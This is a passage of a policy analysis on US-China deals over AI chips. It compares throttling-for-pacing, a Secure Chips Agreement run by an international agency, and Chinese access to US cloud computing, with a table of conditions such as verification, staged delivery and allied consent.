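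China would need a snapback too. If Washington stopped deliveries without cause, Chinese companies could resume whatever they had paused, and Beijing could bring back its controls on rare earths and gallium. That threat may well do more than any statute to keep the United States to its promise. It is a major reason the current trade truce has held, and it would work even on a president who did not respect the original deal.

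Beijing might still fear what the United States would do with its advanced AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how Washington could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Making that promise credible would require both major policy changes and technical breakthroughs, and would be hardest when everyone is certain that only the United States will get the new capabilities. Chips might reassure Beijing a little, because more computing power would leave China less vulnerable if Washington broke its promise, but many in Washington would refuse to send them for the same reason.

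### Three designs

In October 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies had called for a slowdown, the academics Simon Goldstein and Salib proposed trading throttling for pacing. Washington would give up holding back China's AI development, and in return China would join the United States in limiting how fast the most capable systems improve. Both countries would slow down, since China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The United States would use the threat of throttling to get China to negotiate.

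How well this works depends on whether Washington threatens new restrictions or offers to lift existing ones. If it threatens new ones, it doesn't have to deliver anything, but Beijing might expect those restrictions anyway because several chip bills are moving through Congress. If it has to lift existing controls, it faces all the problems of delivery. In either case, pacing is the commitment that inspectors would find hardest to verify.

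*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes making access to chips part of a permanent international system. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if an International AI Agency had certified its regulation of leading AI models. The rules Belfield envisages would require companies to report large training runs in advance, protect their models from theft, open their data centres to auditors and submit to safety tests before release. The agreement would start with a unique number for every advanced chip and a central register, then add random audits and, later, security features built into the chips.

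This design gives Beijing the best protection against a change of president, because an agency would decide whether China qualified. It also penalizes breaches gradually, since a country that lost its certificate would keep its old chips but could not buy newer ones. China would have to help run the agency, or it would be accepting foreign inspectors under rules written by its rival. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the most advanced training in a joint project, and leaves agreements with adversaries to that project's last phase. China may not think access to chips is worth joining such a system, and Belfield expects the institutions to take years or even decades to build. The system would also have less control over developers if they needed far fewer chips or could spread training widely.

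Rhodium Group describes a transactional path in which Chinese companies would rent computing power from American cloud providers. Washington could turn this into an offer of chips for cooperation by asking for a commitment on AI risk in return. The provider could see how much computing power each customer used and could disconnect a customer within hours of a breach. Washington could start with data centres in the United States, which Chinese companies are still allowed to use from abroad. For data centres in other countries, it would have to issue licences under the November rule.

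The offer would expose Beijing to the kind of dependence it has tried to avoid with the H200. Chinese developers already rent a lot of computing power abroad, so they would probably accept if their government let them. Rhodium expects that Washington won't commit fully to either this approach or strict enforcement, because of worries about Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House. That would also make it hard for Washington to promise anything for two years.

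| Condition | Throttling for pacing | Secure Chips Agreement | Access through US cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth more to China than waiting | If China believes the threat | While Chinese chips lag far behind | While China is short of computing power |
| China's side is observable | Pacing is hard to check | At declared sites | Inside the American data centres only |
| Delivery in stages | Not needed for a threat of new controls | Yes, through continuing certification | Yes, month by month |
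| Supply can stop | Washington can carry out the threat | New chips only | Within hours |
| Hard to withdraw without cause | No, Congress can act anyway | Yes, if Washington accepts the agency's decisions | No |
| Allied consent | For chipmaking tools | Essential | Hardly needed for sites in the United States |
| Companies deliver | Not needed for a threat of new controls | Chipmakers must sell to certified countries | Cloud companies must accept the legal risk |

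Washington could make the cloud design more workable by asking for a commitment it can check without inspectors. China might promise, as Mallaby wants, that its companies would not publish the weights of models above an agreed level of danger. A breach would be public, so Washington would know within days and could disconnect Chinese customers at once. But disconnecting them would not remove the weights from the internet. The two governments would also first have to agree on how to measure the danger. Beijing would accept a modest limit in return for a supply it knew might not last.
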